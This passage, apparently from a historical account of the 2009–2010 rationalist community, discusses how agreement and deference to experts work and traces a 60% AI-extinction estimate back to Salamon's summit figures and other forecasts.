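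The theorem does not require the less clever person to adopt the cleverer person's number. Both people can contribute evidence and agree on a number that neither held before they talked. Say that two people both start at 50%, and each privately finds independent evidence that is four times as likely if *A* is true. Each now believes *A* with a probability of 80%. When they share this, each learns of the other's evidence, the odds go from 4:1 to 16:1, and both move to 94%. If the second person's evidence had pointed equally strongly the other way, both would have ended at 50%.

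Deferring to an expert is a special case. If the second person had found no evidence, both would end at the first person's 80%. Blume's approach therefore gives the right answer if he had no evidence to add and the people he trusted were honest, reasoned well and started from a prior he shared. The theorem assumes the experts meet these conditions, but Blume had to judge for himself whether they did. Robin Hanson spoke at the 2009 summit about how society identifies experts. He and the economist Tyler Cowen had argued that most real disagreements persist because people overrate their own reasoning, which Blume at least avoided doing.

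Choosing which experts to defer to was harder. Yudkowsky's critic in the December 2009 thread judged by credentials, and listed the degrees and mathematical papers that Yudkowsky lacked. Yudkowsky thought an intelligent person who read all of LessWrong could see for themselves that the existing projects to build general AI would fail. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, took a position between them. He had posted one of his designs only on a mailing list and his own website, and it still had more than eighty academic citations, so formal publication wasn't essential. But he could ignore academic status because he needed no outside funding, and he told Yudkowsky that pursuing that status might be rational for somebody who did. Newcomers who judged by credentials would have deferred to different people than those who judged by arguments, and Goertzel, who had a doctorate and a long record in AI, thought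 the institute greatly exaggerated the danger.

Blume did not name the people behind the 60% estimate, but he was living with many of them. People who expect extinction are more likely to join an institute that works to prevent it. After months of conversation their estimates are also no longer independent, so ten housemates who all say 60% may provide no more evidence than one.

The 60% extinction estimate may come from Salamon's summit figures. An 80% chance of advanced AI, an 80% chance that it kills everyone without safeguards and a 60% chance that nobody manages the safeguards multiply to a 38% chance of extinction through AI. Adding the 20% chance that nobody ever builds such an AI brings the total to 58%, if humanity dies of something else first in all of those futures. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the 60% extinction estimate came from the same guesses and doesn't separately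 support them.

Blume reported a forecast that if intelligences smarter than humans did not exist by the end of the century, the cause would probably be a massive depression or war that had upset the progress of science. As of 2010, this was consistent with three of the four timeframes Sotala had offered (10, 20 and 50 years) and made only the fourth, 500 years, unlikely. Kurzweil had made a much more specific prediction at the summit the previous October, that a single computer would match the storage and speed of a human brain by around 2029.
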